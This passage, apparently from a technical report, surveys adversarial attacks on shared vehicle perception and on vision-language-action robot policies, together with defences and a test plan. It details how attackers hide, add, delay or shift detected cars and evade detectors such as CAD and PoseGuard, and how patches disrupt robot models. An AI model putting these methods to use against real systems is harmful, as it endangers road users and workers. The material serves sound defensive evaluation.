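The 2023 attacks were the first to combine a chosen target with realistic timing. The group also recorded eight scenarios with three real cars at Mcity, a mock town for testing vehicles, and ran the attacks on the recordings. In one, the victim turned right while the attacker waited on another road. Under early fusion, a false moving car appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and the driving software, Baidu Apollo, stopped to let it pass. In another, the victim pulled out of a parking space in front of a car hidden by the attack. The hidden car reappeared in the last five of 50 frames, too late for Apollo to avoid a collision. The sensor data were real, but the stop and the collision happened in an emulation.

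A false car close to the victim is easy to check, because the victim's own lidar covers that area. Some later attacks therefore put their errors where the victim can't see. *GLST* (2026) describes one that also keeps the false features similar to genuine ones, and *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes another that uses partners' past messages to choose when and where to add an object. Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that such errors are hard to detect but seldom dangerous, since blind spots tend to be far away. In their example, the nearest error was more than 20 metres from the victim. Their argument is weaker at a crossing, where a lorry can hide a car that is about to enter the victim's path.

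### Hiding objects by capturing attention

Many intermediate-fusion networks use a mechanism called attention to decide how much weight each participant gets. At every location on the map, the network compares the victim's features $X_v$ with those of each participant $j$ and turns the resulting scores into weights:

$$s_j=\frac{X_v\cdot X_j}{\sqrt{C}},\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},\qquad \tilde X=\sum_j \alpha_j X_j$$

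$C$ is the number of features per location, and $\tilde X$ is the merged result that the detector uses. The weights add up to 1, so an attacker that raises its own score takes weight away from everyone else, including the victim's own sensors. If $N$ participants start with equal scores and the attacker raises its score by $\Delta$, its weight becomes

$$\alpha_a=\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+N-1}$$

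At the junction, with four participants, a $\Delta$ of 3 raises the attacker's weight from 25% to 87%. With 50 participants, the same increase gives only 29%, but a $\Delta$ of 6 gives 89%. Honest partners dilute the attacker's weight in proportion to their number, but that weight grows exponentially with $\Delta$ until it nears 1. A large $\Delta$ doesn't require a large change to any one feature, because the score is a sum of many products and small changes add up, as they did across the hand detector's input pixels.

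*From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) presents SOMBRA, an attack that exploits this weakness. It searches for a change that both raises the attacker's attention weight and makes the detector more confident that the target's location is empty. The attacker receives data only from the victim, which is realistic when other partners are out of its radio range. On the simulated OPV2V dataset, SOMBRA hid a chosen car in 97% to 99.6% of frames on three fusion networks and in about 78% on a fourth, Where2comm. The success rate was almost the same whether or not the target was in the victim's own view.

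An earlier attack had a success rate of only 15% on AttFusion, one of the three networks, compared with 99.6% for SOMBRA. Part of that gap may come from the scoring rule, because Wang and colleagues counted a frame as a success only if the target was hidden and there were no more than two false boxes, and the earlier attack tends to create many. On V2VAM, another of the networks, the earlier attack hid slightly more of the visible targets than SOMBRA did, but it reduced AP to 0.01. SOMBRA's main advantage is that it does so little other damage. On AttFusion, it hid the chosen car in nearly every frame while lowering AP only from 0.91 to 0.90.

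The researchers also simulated a traffic jam with 50 cooperating cars, where each would get a weight of about 2% if the network treated them equally. The attacker still captured over 90% of the victim's attention without changing any feature by more than 0.1. This time it tried to hide every object, and AttFusion missed 99% of them. AttFusion already missed 40% without an attack, because so many cars also dilute one another's honest data. Adding cars therefore does not automatically make shared perception safer if the network lets one car dominate the result.

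Computing the change took about 51 milliseconds per frame on a test vehicle's computer, which is short enough for a 100-millisecond cycle but slightly too long for a 50-millisecond one.

### Making the result arrive too late

An attacker can also leave the victim with no usable result. A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes. A filtering step called non-maximum suppression then keeps the most confident box in each cluster and deletes the others. It compares boxes in pairs, which requires up to $M(M-1)/2$ comparisons for $M$ boxes.

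Wang, Song and colleagues, in *CP-FREEZER* (2026), designed false features that make the detector propose as many boxes as possible. The boxes have plausible sizes and heights and are spread out so that the filter can't delete many of them early. On AttFusion, the average number of proposals rose from 44 to 1,236, increasing the number of possible pairs from 946 to about 763,000. Total processing time rose less steeply, by a factor of more than 90, to over 3 seconds per frame on a test vehicle's computer. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers 42 metres in that time.

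Wang and colleagues counted the attack as successful on any frame that took longer than 1.5 seconds to process, and every frame on that computer did. They measured computing time, and whether a car would crash depends on what it does while it waits. Jamming the radio would be less harmful, because the victim would go back to its own sensors. In this attack, the victim's own data pass through the same overloaded filter, so it loses its own detections as well. Checks on the detected objects don't help, because they can't begin until the detections exist.

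### Moving a visible car by half a metre

The attacks described so far add, hide or delay something, and each leaves a large error that somebody might notice. Zhang and colleagues' PosePert attack (May 2026) only shifts the perceived position of a car that the victim can already see, by no more than half a metre in any frame. These small errors pass through the tracker and the predictor until the planner brakes for a car that never left its lane.

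The attacker picks a car close to the victim, usually in the next lane, and computes the features that the car would produce in a slightly different place. It strengthens these features before sending them, because honest partners' features outweigh false ones of ordinary strength. The researchers measured how well the detected box matched the intended one by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. In one example, this overlap was 0.31 at ordinary strength and 0.71 at one and a half times that strength. It fell to 0.61 at three times, because the features were so unusual that the detector distorted the box. After this strengthening, a small network trained in advance corrects the features for each scene. The whole computation took 36 milliseconds on a server, about half as long as a method based on one gradient step.

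A simple calculation shows how a half-metre shift in a car's perceived position can lead a predictor to expect a lane change. If the shift builds up over three frames, or 0.3 seconds, the car seems to move sideways at about 1.7 metres per second. Extending this motion for two seconds puts the car 3.3 metres to the side, about the width of a lane. The measured errors were similar. A shift of half a metre per frame produced a tracking error of about 1.4 metres, which the predictor enlarged to between 3 and 5 metres.

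The group tested the attack in several ways, and the results are easy to confuse:

| Test | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single simulated frames, shifts of 0.5 to 2 m | Overlap with the intended box above 0.5 | 75–94% |
| Logged simulated traffic, shifts up to 0.5 m | Predicted path comes within 3 m of the victim | 19–50% |
| Logged real traffic, shifts up to 0.5 m | The same | 7–11% |
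| Closed-loop simulation, car moved into the lane | Victim brakes on a clear road | 9 of 12 runs (75%) |
| Closed-loop simulation, car moved out of the lane | Victim brakes late, with a higher risk of collision | 4 of 10 runs (40%) |

A car in a log can't react, so the second and third rows show predictions that would probably have triggered braking, not actual braking. The 102 simulated cases all come from 13 scenarios, so they aren't all independent. The much lower rate in real traffic is a reason to be cautious about the simulated figures, though it is based on only 45 cases.

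The closed-loop runs are the best evidence that the attack affects driving. In the move-in runs, the victim slowed by 11.7 kilometres per hour on average, about half its speed, within a second. In the move-out runs, the attack shifted the perceived position of a stopped car that was slightly blocking the lane. When the attack succeeded, the victim began to brake with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision, instead of 2.6. It hit the stopped car in at least two of these runs, at 12 and 13.5 kilometres per hour.

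With so few runs, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95% for needless braking and from 12% to 74% for late braking. Only the victim and the attacker shared data in these simulations, so no honest partner contradicted the false position. The JUNCTION would have two honest partners. In the single-frame tests, one to three honest cars weakened the attack slightly but did not stop it, so honest partners would probably lower the closed-loop rates, but not to zero.

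Tracking and planning can stop an attack that has already fooled the detector. In some cases the tracker smoothed the shift away. In another, the false lane change happened so far ahead that the planner ignored it. A car crossing at right angles moved away too fast for a small sideways shift to matter. Defences that look for large disagreements between partners flagged at most about 13% of the half-metre shifts.

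### Whether mixed fleets are safer

When all the cars run the same perception model, an attacker can study its own copy. A fleet from several manufacturers, with different sensors and networks, might be harder to attack, but its cars can share features only if something translates between them, and the attacker can use that translation too.

In September 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues tested this in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* with an attack called HetPoison. They trained a network in advance to generate a harmful change from the features that cars broadcast. The network then takes about 2 milliseconds to produce the change for a new frame on a computer built for vehicles and robots, with no further access to the victim's model. They compared HetPoison with random changes of the same size and with a slow search that used the victim's model and the correct answers for every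 frame. The table gives AP on simulated data at the looser matching threshold.

| System | How it handles different features | No attack | Random change | HetPoison | Slow search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP | Small networks convert to and from a common format | 0.899 | 0.716 | 0.063 | 0.136 |
| HEAL | Each sender learns to produce a common format | 0.866 | 0.744 | 0.200 | 0.277 |
| UniTrans | One large network translates between all types | 0.882 | 0.866 | 0.128 | 0.062 |
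| GenComm | The receiver regenerates the features from a short summary | 0.880 | 0.877 | 0.768 | 0.369 |
| CodeFilling | Senders choose codes from a shared list | 0.876 | 0.873 | 0.709 | 0.800 |

The random change serves as a control, like a random pattern in a patch test. The perturbation budget was large, since each feature could change by at least as much as the victim's own value at that location. On STAMP, a random change of that size lowered AP by 0.18, and a well-chosen one lowered it by a further 0.65.

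Different sensors did little to protect three of the five systems. For comparison, HetPoison reduced V2VAM, whose cars all use the same kind of network, from 0.957 to 0.043. The slow search did better on UniTrans and GenComm, but it took 2.3 to 28.6 seconds per frame, so a partner on the road couldn't use it.

The attacker doesn't always need to know which system the victim uses. A network trained against HEAL reduced STAMP to 0.072, and one trained against STAMP reduced HEAL to 0.204. Attacks made for those systems had almost the same effect. With PosePert, Zhang and colleagues found that 87.5% of the shifts succeeded when the victim's car used a different type of network from the attacker's, compared with 73.3% when both used the same type. They think this is because the translation preserves the car's false position.

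CodeFilling held up much better. Its senders replace each group of features with the nearest entry from a shared list and transmit only the entry's number, so an attacker can send only entries on the list. Attacks trained on the other systems barely changed its AP, which stayed at about 0.85. It also sacrificed little accuracy in ordinary use. On real recordings, HetPoison lowered its AP by at most 0.04. GenComm had looked fairly robust in simulation, but its AP fell from 0.771 to 0.153 on one set of real recordings.

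Wang and colleagues estimated that the worst possible choice of codes would reduce CodeFilling's AP to 0.686. That can't be a true limit, because HetPoison reduced it to 0.646 when they raised its budget by half. Discrete codes are therefore a promising obstacle to attacks, but not a guarantee against them. Overall AP also doesn't show which detections were lost. HetPoison removed 6% of the objects that CodeFilling had detected within 20 metres, 37% of those beyond 40 metres, and 98% of those that only a partner's lidar could see, which are the main reason for sharing data.

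On STAMP, the attack erased half of the objects that only the victim's own lidar had recorded. A car that merges its data with a partner's before detecting objects can therefore miss an object it would have detected alone. The study measured only detection, so it doesn't show how often a car would then crash.

### A test plan for the JUNCTION

AP alone would miss several of these attacks. SOMBRA changed it by only 0.01 while hiding the one car that mattered, and PosePert leaves every car on the list. AP is still worth recording because it helps locate a failure. If AP drops sharply but the car drives safely, the later steps have compensated for the error. When the car brakes hard but AP barely changes, the fault probably lies in one object or in how the tracker handled it.

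The plan below pairs each attack with a driving situation in which it could do harm.

| Attack | Situation | Comparison without an attack | Driving outcome to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a car | Ego vehicle crosses an empty junction | Honest partners | Needless stops and speed lost |
| Hide a car | Ego vehicle turns across an oncoming car, first hidden from it and then in its view | The same partner sends nothing | Collisions and shortest time to collision |
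| Shift a car by up to half a metre | A car drives alongside, or blocks part of the lane | Random position errors of the same size | Needless braking and late braking |
| Delay the result | Ego vehicle approaches at normal speed | Ordinary heavy traffic | Longest time without new detections and distance covered |

For each attack, the tester also needs a run in which the partner sends random changes of the same size, to check whether the attack does more harm than its size alone would. The run with a silent partner shows what the ego vehicle would lose by ignoring that partner. In Wang and colleagues' real recordings, silencing the attacker changed AP by no more than 0.011, while its false data lowered AP by about 0.4 for HEAL and STAMP. A partner that adds so little on average may still be the only one that sees a particular hidden car, so the tester should score such cars separately.

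The number of attackers, their knowledge and their time limits should follow the threat model. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) lets the attacker control any number of participants from one to all but one, which at the JUNCTION means one, two or three. With PosePert, a second attacker raised the average overlap with the intended box from 0.53 to 0.62, and a third raised it only to 0.64. Two attackers are therefore the most informative case after one. The run with three attackers tests the fallback. If the cars use different models, the tester should also train the attack on one model and try it on another.

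As in the tests of a single robot, the strongest attacks on recorded data should next be tried in a closed-loop simulation with the real tracker, planner and braking limits. A few cases should then be tested on a closed track, at low speed and with soft targets. The recordings should come from the junction itself where possible. Most of the published results rely on OPV2V and come from two overlapping groups of researchers, so a weakness or strength specific to that dataset could affect all of them.

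The number of runs limits how low a collision rate a test can establish. If $n$ independent runs produce no collision, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Ten clean runs are compatible with a collision rate of over 25%, and it takes about 300 to bring the upper limit down to 1%. Repeating one situation 300 times tests only that situation, so the runs should vary the speeds, the traffic and the attacker's position.

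Finally, the tester should run every situation with sharing switched off, as a baseline. With one dishonest partner, the ego vehicle should cause no more collisions than it does in those runs, and its needless stops should stay within a limit set before testing. If it causes more collisions, sharing has made the vehicle less safe in a situation that the threat model covers.

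## Choosing a defence for shared perception

Nearly all published defences against dishonest partners check partners' data against the ego vehicle's own view, other partners' data or the previous frame. They differ mainly in what they compare and how large a difference they tolerate.

### Sampling partners until the results agree

Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) proposed the ROBOSAC defence in *Among Us*. (This is not the Li team that studied cooperative learning.) The ego vehicle first detects objects from its own data alone. It then picks a small random group of partners, merges their feature maps with its own and detects objects again. If the two lists of bounding boxes match well enough, it accepts the merged result. Otherwise, it tries another random group. If no group passes within a fixed number of tries, the vehicle uses only its own sensors.

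The number of draws depends on how likely a sample is to contain no liar. With $n$ partners, $k$ liars and samples of size $s$, that probability is

$$q=\binom{n-k}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}$$

and the chance that $N$ independent draws all contain a liar is $(1-q)^N$. Five partners form ten possible pairs. With one liar, six of the pairs are clean, so $q=0.6$. The chance of missing a clean pair is $0.4^5=1.02\%$ after five draws and 0.41% after six, so 99% confidence takes six draws. With two liars, only three pairs are clean, $q$ falls to 0.3, and the vehicle needs 13 draws.

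Li and colleagues' formula gives 5 and 11 because it assumes that the vehicle could choose the same partner twice in one sample. It therefore slightly underestimates the number of samples needed. Random draws are also wasteful in such a small team because they can repeat pairs. With one liar, four of the ten pairs contain it, so a vehicle that never repeats a pair is certain to find a clean one by the fifth try. With two liars, it is certain to find one by the eighth.

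On a fast graphics card, detection took 17 milliseconds from the vehicle's own data and 27 milliseconds for each draw merged with it. At the ten frames per second used in the JUNCTION, three draws would fill the whole 100-millisecond cycle. If one of five partners sends false data, three draws have a 94% chance of including at least one pair of honest partners. With two such partners, the chance falls to 66%.

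ROBOSAC was tested in a simulated scene with six vehicles, one of them hostile. Average precision (AP) was 0.64 when a vehicle used only its own sensors, 0.78 with three honest partners, and 0.40 under attack without a defence. ROBOSAC restored it to 0.77 using up to seven draws. It also worked against attacks it had not been designed for. The AP of a detector trained to resist one attack fell from 0.76 to 0.43 under another, whereas ROBOSAC still reached 0.75.

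However, those attacks caused errors all over the scene. If the ego vehicle sees 20 cars and a malicious partner adds a fake one, 20 of the 21 boxes still match. A threshold strict enough to reject the fake car would also reject a real car that an honest partner reports and the ego vehicle can't see, which is when sharing perception is useful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a subtle but dangerous change could get past their check, although they knew of no such attack at the time.

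### Comparing maps of free and occupied space

Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), which checks particular places instead of whole lists. Each vehicle removes the ground points from its lidar data and groups the rest into objects. It marks the objects as occupied and the visible ground in front of them as free. It marks everything behind an object, or more than about 50 metres away, as unknown. The vehicle then sends its partners this map and each object's motion, which they can use to correct for timing differences.

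The receiver looks for places that one vehicle's map marks as free and another's marks as occupied. It trusts its own map where that map covers the place, and otherwise treats the place as unknown. It then compares the merged map with the detected objects. A detected object in free space suggests a false car, and an occupied area with no detected object suggests a hidden one. An attacker can falsify its own map but can't change what honest vehicles recorded.

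In 2023, the researchers reported that CAD detected 91.5% of attacks with a false-positive rate below 3%, but their detailed results for individual attacks show lower detection rates of 81% to 84%. False positives were more common for small objects, at about 14% for pedestrians and 6% for cyclists. In the Mcity recordings, data from an uncompromised car exposed a fake car 15 metres from the victim. In another scenario, the victim's own map revealed a hidden car 2.1 seconds before a possible collision.

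These attacks added or removed whole cars, and a false car covers about 10 square metres. Moving a 4.5-metre-long car sideways by half a metre covers only 2.25 square metres of new ground, which is below CAD's alarm threshold of about 2.7 square metres in one example from Zhang and colleagues (2026). A lower threshold would catch more of these shifts, but it would also raise alarms for accidental position errors of the same size.

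### Comparing features

LUCIA, proposed in the same paper as SOMBRA, compares the feature maps themselves. It measures how far each participant's map is from the others and assigns lower trust scores to participants whose maps are distant. The network then gives those participants less weight, rather than accepting or rejecting any of them outright.

LUCIA works well against a single attacker that changes many features. *GLST* (2026) tested it against an attack that puts errors where the ego vehicle is uncertain. One attacker lowered AP from 0.91 to 0.37, and LUCIA restored it to 0.85. But PosePert, the attack that shifts a visible car, changes only about 50 of roughly 140,000 locations on the map, so the attacker's average trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494, far too little to affect the result.

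The names in this family are confusing. CP-Guard+ compares features, but the earlier CP-Guard samples partners and compares detections, much as ROBOSAC does.

### Trust built up over time

A vehicle can also keep a record of how its partners behaved. ROBOSAC ran at 37 frames per second with a fixed team but only 14 with a changing one, because in a fixed team it could stop checking once it had found enough honest partners. An attacker could exploit this by sending honest data until the checks stop and false data afterwards.

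A defence called MATE continually updates its trust in each partner according to whether other observations confirm the partner's reports. To do this fairly, it must track objects and work out which ones each partner should be able to see. But it caught at most 5% of PosePert's shifts, because a slightly displaced car looks like confirmation.

At the JUNCTION, cars may meet for only a few seconds. A trust record is therefore more useful for the roadside unit, which a regular commuter passes every day, than for other cars.

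### Checking the objects that affect driving

PoseGuard, which Zhang and colleagues developed alongside PosePert, first selects objects whose predicted paths come close to the ego vehicle's, then keeps those for which the merged detection disagrees with the vehicle's own. For each remaining object, it cuts out the surrounding part of each participant's feature map and measures how much these pieces differ. A change that would be lost in an average over the whole map is easy to see in such a small area.

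At a 5% false-positive rate, PoseGuard caught 58% to 84% of attacks that shifted a car by up to half a metre in simulated traffic. In real recordings, it caught 49% to 53%. These rates cover only the last step and apply only if the earlier steps picked out the right object.

A more serious weakness is that PoseGuard mainly detects when the attacker has strengthened its false features, which PosePert does to outweigh honest partners. When the attacker left them at normal strength, PoseGuard caught only 9% to 15% of attacks. On the AttFusion network, this weaker attack still moved the detected box to the intended place in 42% of single-frame tests, compared with 75% for the full attack. If detection and success are independent, 38% of the weaker attacks succeed undetected, compared with 3% of the full ones.

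An attacker who knows about PoseGuard would therefore choose the weaker attack. The researchers did not test whether the weaker attack can still make a car brake, so the 58% to 84% range is best read as PoseGuard's performance against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

### Which defence catches which attack

The table shows the percentage of attacks that each defence caught in simulated traffic. The figures for scattered errors, false cars and hidden cars come from *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026), and those for shifted cars come from Zhang and colleagues (2026).

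| Defence | Errors all over the scene | False car | Hidden car | Car shifted 0.5–2 m | Car shifted up to 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | 100% | 12% | 14% | At most 5% | – |
| CP-Guard | 100% | 18% | 21% | – | – |
| CAD | 100% | 84% | 90% | 47–73% | 5–13% |
| LUCIA | – | – | – | 7–10% | 5–9% |
| PoseGuard | – | – | – | 96–99% | 58–84% |

ROBOSAC and CP-Guard stop every crude attack but very few targeted ones. LUCIA's results for shifted cars are barely better than chance, since an alarm that went off randomly 5% of the time would also catch 5% of attacks. CAD and PoseGuard complement each other, because CAD catches most false and hidden cars and PoseGuard catches most small shifts, but running both means accepting the false alarms of both.

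### Why false alarms matter

Suppose a defence wrongly raises an alarm in 3% of honest frames. At ten frames per second, that is 18 false alarms a minute. If $\pi$ is the proportion of frames under attack, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the proportion of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

With one frame in 10,000 under attack, a detection rate of $d=0.915$ and a false alarm rate of $f=0.03$, only about 0.3% of alarms are real. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this, because nearly all the alarms come from frames that are not under attack.

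Neither CAD's nor PoseGuard's published rate is per frame, so a designer can't put either directly into this formula. CAD's rate covers all the detections in a lidar image, and honest perception errors are included among the things CAD should catch. If a 3% false-alarm rate applied separately to each of 20 cars, and the errors were independent, 46% of honest frames would contain at least one false alarm. However, over 80% of CAD's false alarms were more than 60 metres from any honest vehicle, so a car could safely ignore most of them.

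PoseGuard's 5% false alarm rate applies to objects that have reached its last step. One such object in every frame would cause 30 false alarms a minute, but one in every hundred frames would cause about one every three minutes. The paper does not measure how often objects reach that step in ordinary traffic. For the JUNCTION, the operator should record false alarms per hour of normal driving with the whole defence running.

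The car could also wait for three alarms in a row. If frames were independent, a 3% rate would then produce about one false alarm an hour. In practice there would be more, because a lorry that triggers a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next. Waiting also takes 0.3 seconds, and PosePert plans its shifts over just three frames.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the car does in response. Emergency braking 18 times a minute would be dangerous. Ignoring one partner's data about one object is much less risky, so a car can do it often.

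### An attack that looks for gaps in coverage

CAD depends on an honest vehicle seeing the place where the attacker makes its change. The MVIG attack, from *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, exploits this by learning where the participants' views overlap. It uses their maps from recent frames to predict which places they will cover poorly two frames ahead. The attacker then adds a false car there, and stops if the chance of success becomes too low.

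CAD caught 84% of false cars from an earlier attack but only 32% of those from MVIG, a relative reduction of 62% (the paper's headline figure). Sharing the maps helps the attacker because they show exactly what each vehicle can't see. Encrypting them would not prevent this, since the attacker is a legitimate recipient. If the vehicles don't share maps, MVIG estimates them from the feature maps.

MVIG has limits, though. CAD still caught 78% of its attempts to hide a car, presumably because the attacker can't choose where a real car is. A tracker may ignore an object that appears only once, but when a false car stayed for three further frames, CAD's detection rate rose from 32% to 63%. The attack also worked best when it could search a wide area, and a false car far from the victim is less likely to affect the victim's driving.

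Better coverage is the natural countermeasure. In the 2023 tests, honest vehicles' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim. The remaining 4.4% is about 124 square metres, enough room for a dozen false cars. The junction's operator can reduce these gaps by placing the roadside unit where parked lorries are least likely to block its view.

### Several liars

Two liars that send similar data can make each other look trustworthy. Suppose each of the JUNCTION's four participants sends one number, with honest participants sending 0 and liars sending 1. A single liar's average distance from the others is 1, while each honest participant's is 1/3. With two liars, everyone's average distance is 2/3, so a defence that relies on this distance can't tell liars from honest participants. With three liars, the ego vehicle is the only honest participant, and its average distance is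 the largest, so it looks like the liar.

LUCIA showed the same weakness in *GLST*'s tests, where its AP fell from 0.85 with one attacker to 0.25 with two and 0.11 with four. The paper's own defence, also called GLST, measures the distance between whole feature maps, looks more closely at places where the ego vehicle is uncertain, and checks whether each partner's pattern of features resembles the ego vehicle's. Its AP was 0.82 with one attacker, 0.79 with two and 0.67 with four.

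GLST is clearly the better choice against several attackers of this kind. But in the test, the ego vehicle was honest and each attacker prepared its data independently. Attackers that coordinate, or that know how GLST calculates trust, might do more damage.

### An ego vehicle with compromised sensors

ROBOSAC, CAD and GLST all use the ego vehicle's own data as a reference. If someone is attacking its lidar with a laser, that reference is wrong, and so is the sensor data the vehicle would fall back on. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) therefore proposes PRBI, a defence that uses the previous frame as the reference, since detections change little from one frame to the next when there is no attack. The similarity between successive frames was about 0.8 without an attack and rarely above 0.3 during one.

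In each frame, PRBI splits the participants, including the ego vehicle, into two groups and compares each group's detections with the reference. It records which participants were in the groups that passed. If the groups are random, each malicious participant has about a one-in-two chance of being left out of a given group, so a group excludes all $k$ of them with probability of about $2^{-k}$. PRBI therefore estimates $k$ from the share of checks that pass. If a quarter pass, $k$ is probably two. It then looks for the participants that have never been in a group that passed.

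With five vehicles, PRBI needed about 2.5 checks per frame on average, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC. When two of the five were compromised and the fusion network was V2VNet, PRBI raised average precision (AP) from 0.11–0.17 to about 0.70. AP was 0.81 when every vehicle shared honest data, and 0.56 when a single vehicle relied on its own uncompromised sensors. PRBI identified every attacker in these tests, but in one setting it also wrongly flagged 6% of honest vehicles as attackers.

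The method assumes that the first frame is clean. It becomes slow in larger groups, taking about 100 frames to settle with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20. At ten frames per second, that is 10 to 50 seconds, by which time many cars would have left the junction. The method also relies on large changes, so it would probably miss one false car among 20 real ones, where the similarity would still be 20/21.

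### An object that only one partner can see

Suppose a lorry blocks the ego vehicle's view, and the only partner that can see behind it reports a motorcycle about to come out. The report may be true or fabricated. If the fabricated data are good enough, the ego vehicle receives exactly the same messages in both cases, so any rule based on those messages must give the same answer. The vehicle will either ignore some real motorcycles or slow down for some false ones. Another sensor with a view behind the lorry could remove this trade-off, but a better algorithm can't.

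The vehicle can still choose the less harmful mistake. Let $b$ be the harm from slowing down for nothing, which gentle braking keeps small, and $c$ the harm from ignoring a real motorcycle. The vehicle should slow down whenever the probability that the report is true exceeds $b/(b+c)$. If a collision is a hundred times worse than a needless slowdown, that threshold is about 1%.

A malicious partner can also leave out a motorcycle that only it can see. The ego vehicle is then no worse off than it would be without that partner, as long as it doesn't treat the missing report as proof that the road is clear.

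### A choice for the JUNCTION

The safest way to use shared data at the JUNCTION is to let partners add warnings but never remove them. The ego vehicle should run its own detector separately and keep every object it finds, whatever the merged result shows. This takes only 17 milliseconds per frame on Li and colleagues' hardware, and it protects the vehicle's own detections from attacks that overload the merged detector. CAD can then check reports about places the ego vehicle can't see, and PoseGuard can check nearby cars whose position would change how the ego vehicle drives.

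| Situation | What the ego vehicle does | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Its own sensors see the object clearly | Uses its own measured position | Some accuracy |
| Partners report a hidden object and no honest-looking map contradicts them | Slows down in good time | Time, if the report is false |
| Partners disagree about a hidden place | Treats the place as unknown and prepares to stop | Time |
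| One partner contradicts its own clear view at close range | Ignores that partner until it has left the junction | Anything only that partner can see |
| The shared result is late, or several partners contradict its own clear view | Ignores all partners | All warnings about hidden objects |

Ignoring a partner after a single contradiction would be too strict, since an honest partner's position errors can reach half a metre. The operator should use recordings of normal traffic at the junction to set how large a disagreement must be, and how long it must last, before a partner is ignored. Deciding when a view is "clear" is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest discarding partners' data when a car's own sensors are sufficient, but they consider doing this reliably without losing hidden objects an open problem.

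These rules reduce the harm even when two of the three partners send false data. Those two can make the car slow down, but they can't erase a vehicle that the car's own sensors have detected or make the car drive faster into an area it can't see. If all three partners send false data, the car still has its own sensors. The operator still has to test for needless braking, which remains possible.

The car also has to drive more slowly than sharing could allow. Suppose it needs half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If it can see only 10 metres ahead, it can drive at no more than about 30 kilometres per hour and still stop in that distance. If an honest partner confirmed that 20 metres were clear, it could drive at about 46. Under these rules it stays at 30, because the partner might be sending false data.

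A car that ignores all its partners also loses their warnings. In Li and colleagues' simulation, working alone lowered average precision (AP) from 0.78 to 0.64. Driving slowly makes up for part of this loss, but it protects the car much less from a driver who runs a red light while hidden behind a parked lorry. A partner on the other side of the lorry could have seen that driver coming.

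## Testing and defending learned robot control

At the JUNCTION, a false position must pass through a tracker, a predictor and a planner before a car brakes, and any of them may remove the error. Some newer robots don't have these separate steps. They use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a single large network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, so designers have no list of detected objects to check.

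### From images and words to movements

Suppose the arm in the CELL runs a VLA model, and the worker asks it for a bracket. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, describe the usual inputs and outputs. At each decision, the model receives the instruction, the current image from each camera and the arm's own state, such as its joint angles. An encoder turns small squares of each image into lists of numbers called tokens. The network combines these with the words and outputs an action:

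$$a_t=(\Delta p,\ \Delta r,\ g)$$

Here $\Delta p$ is three numbers for how far the gripper should move in each direction, $\Delta r$ is three more for how far it should turn, and $g$ opens or closes it. Many models output a "chunk" of several actions at once. The controller carries out some of them, then runs the model again on new images.

A wrong action also affects later decisions. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, write the loop as

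$$a_t=f(x_t,l),\qquad s_{t+1}=\mathcal{T}(s_t,a_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the image, $l$ the instruction, $s_t$ the state of the robot and its surroundings, and $\mathcal{T}$ the physics that turns one state into the next. The next image shows the new state, so one bad movement changes everything the camera records afterwards.

Whether the error then grows depends on how well the model corrects it. As a rough illustration, let $e_t$ be the gripper's distance from its proper path, $b$ the error that a patch adds at each step, and $k$ the share of the existing error that the model corrects:

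$$e_{t+1}=(1-k)\,e_t+b$$

With $b=2$ millimetres and $k=0.2$, the error levels off at $b/k$, or 10 millimetres. If the patch also prevents any correction, $k$ is zero and the error reaches 10 centimetres after 50 steps. The error could be even larger if the gripper ends up somewhere unlike anything in the training data, because the model may then move it further away. Wang, Han and colleagues found that tasks with short, tightly constrained movements were harder to disrupt, which they attribute to the robot correcting small deviations in time.

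Attacks on learned control are older than VLA models. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) used the fast gradient sign method against policies trained by reinforcement learning to play Atari games. Small changes to the screen images sharply lowered the policies' scores.

### One patch, five policies

In November 2026, Liu, Lin and colleagues published a large test with a proper control, *One Patch, Many Policies*. They used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 tasks in four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). They placed a square patch, 25 centimetres wide, beneath the first object the robot had to move, and optimised only the patch's colours.

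To do this, they needed full access to one policy, FastWAM. They ran it on the same scene with and without the patch and compared the internal numbers it computes just before it outputs actions. They then adjusted the patch's colours to make the two sets of numbers as different as possible. Because this method doesn't require choosing a particular wrong movement, the same patch can be used for many tasks. They made two versions. Patch A maximised the overall difference between the two sets, and patch B maximised only the difference in their direction.

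The table shows average task success over 400 simulated runs per policy and condition. FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models, which are similar to VLA models but also learn how a scene will change. The other two are VLA models. Of the five policies, the optimisation used only FastWAM.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 35.25% | 32.5% |
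| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 41.75% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 41.25% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 49.25% | 50% |
| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 24.25% | 26% |

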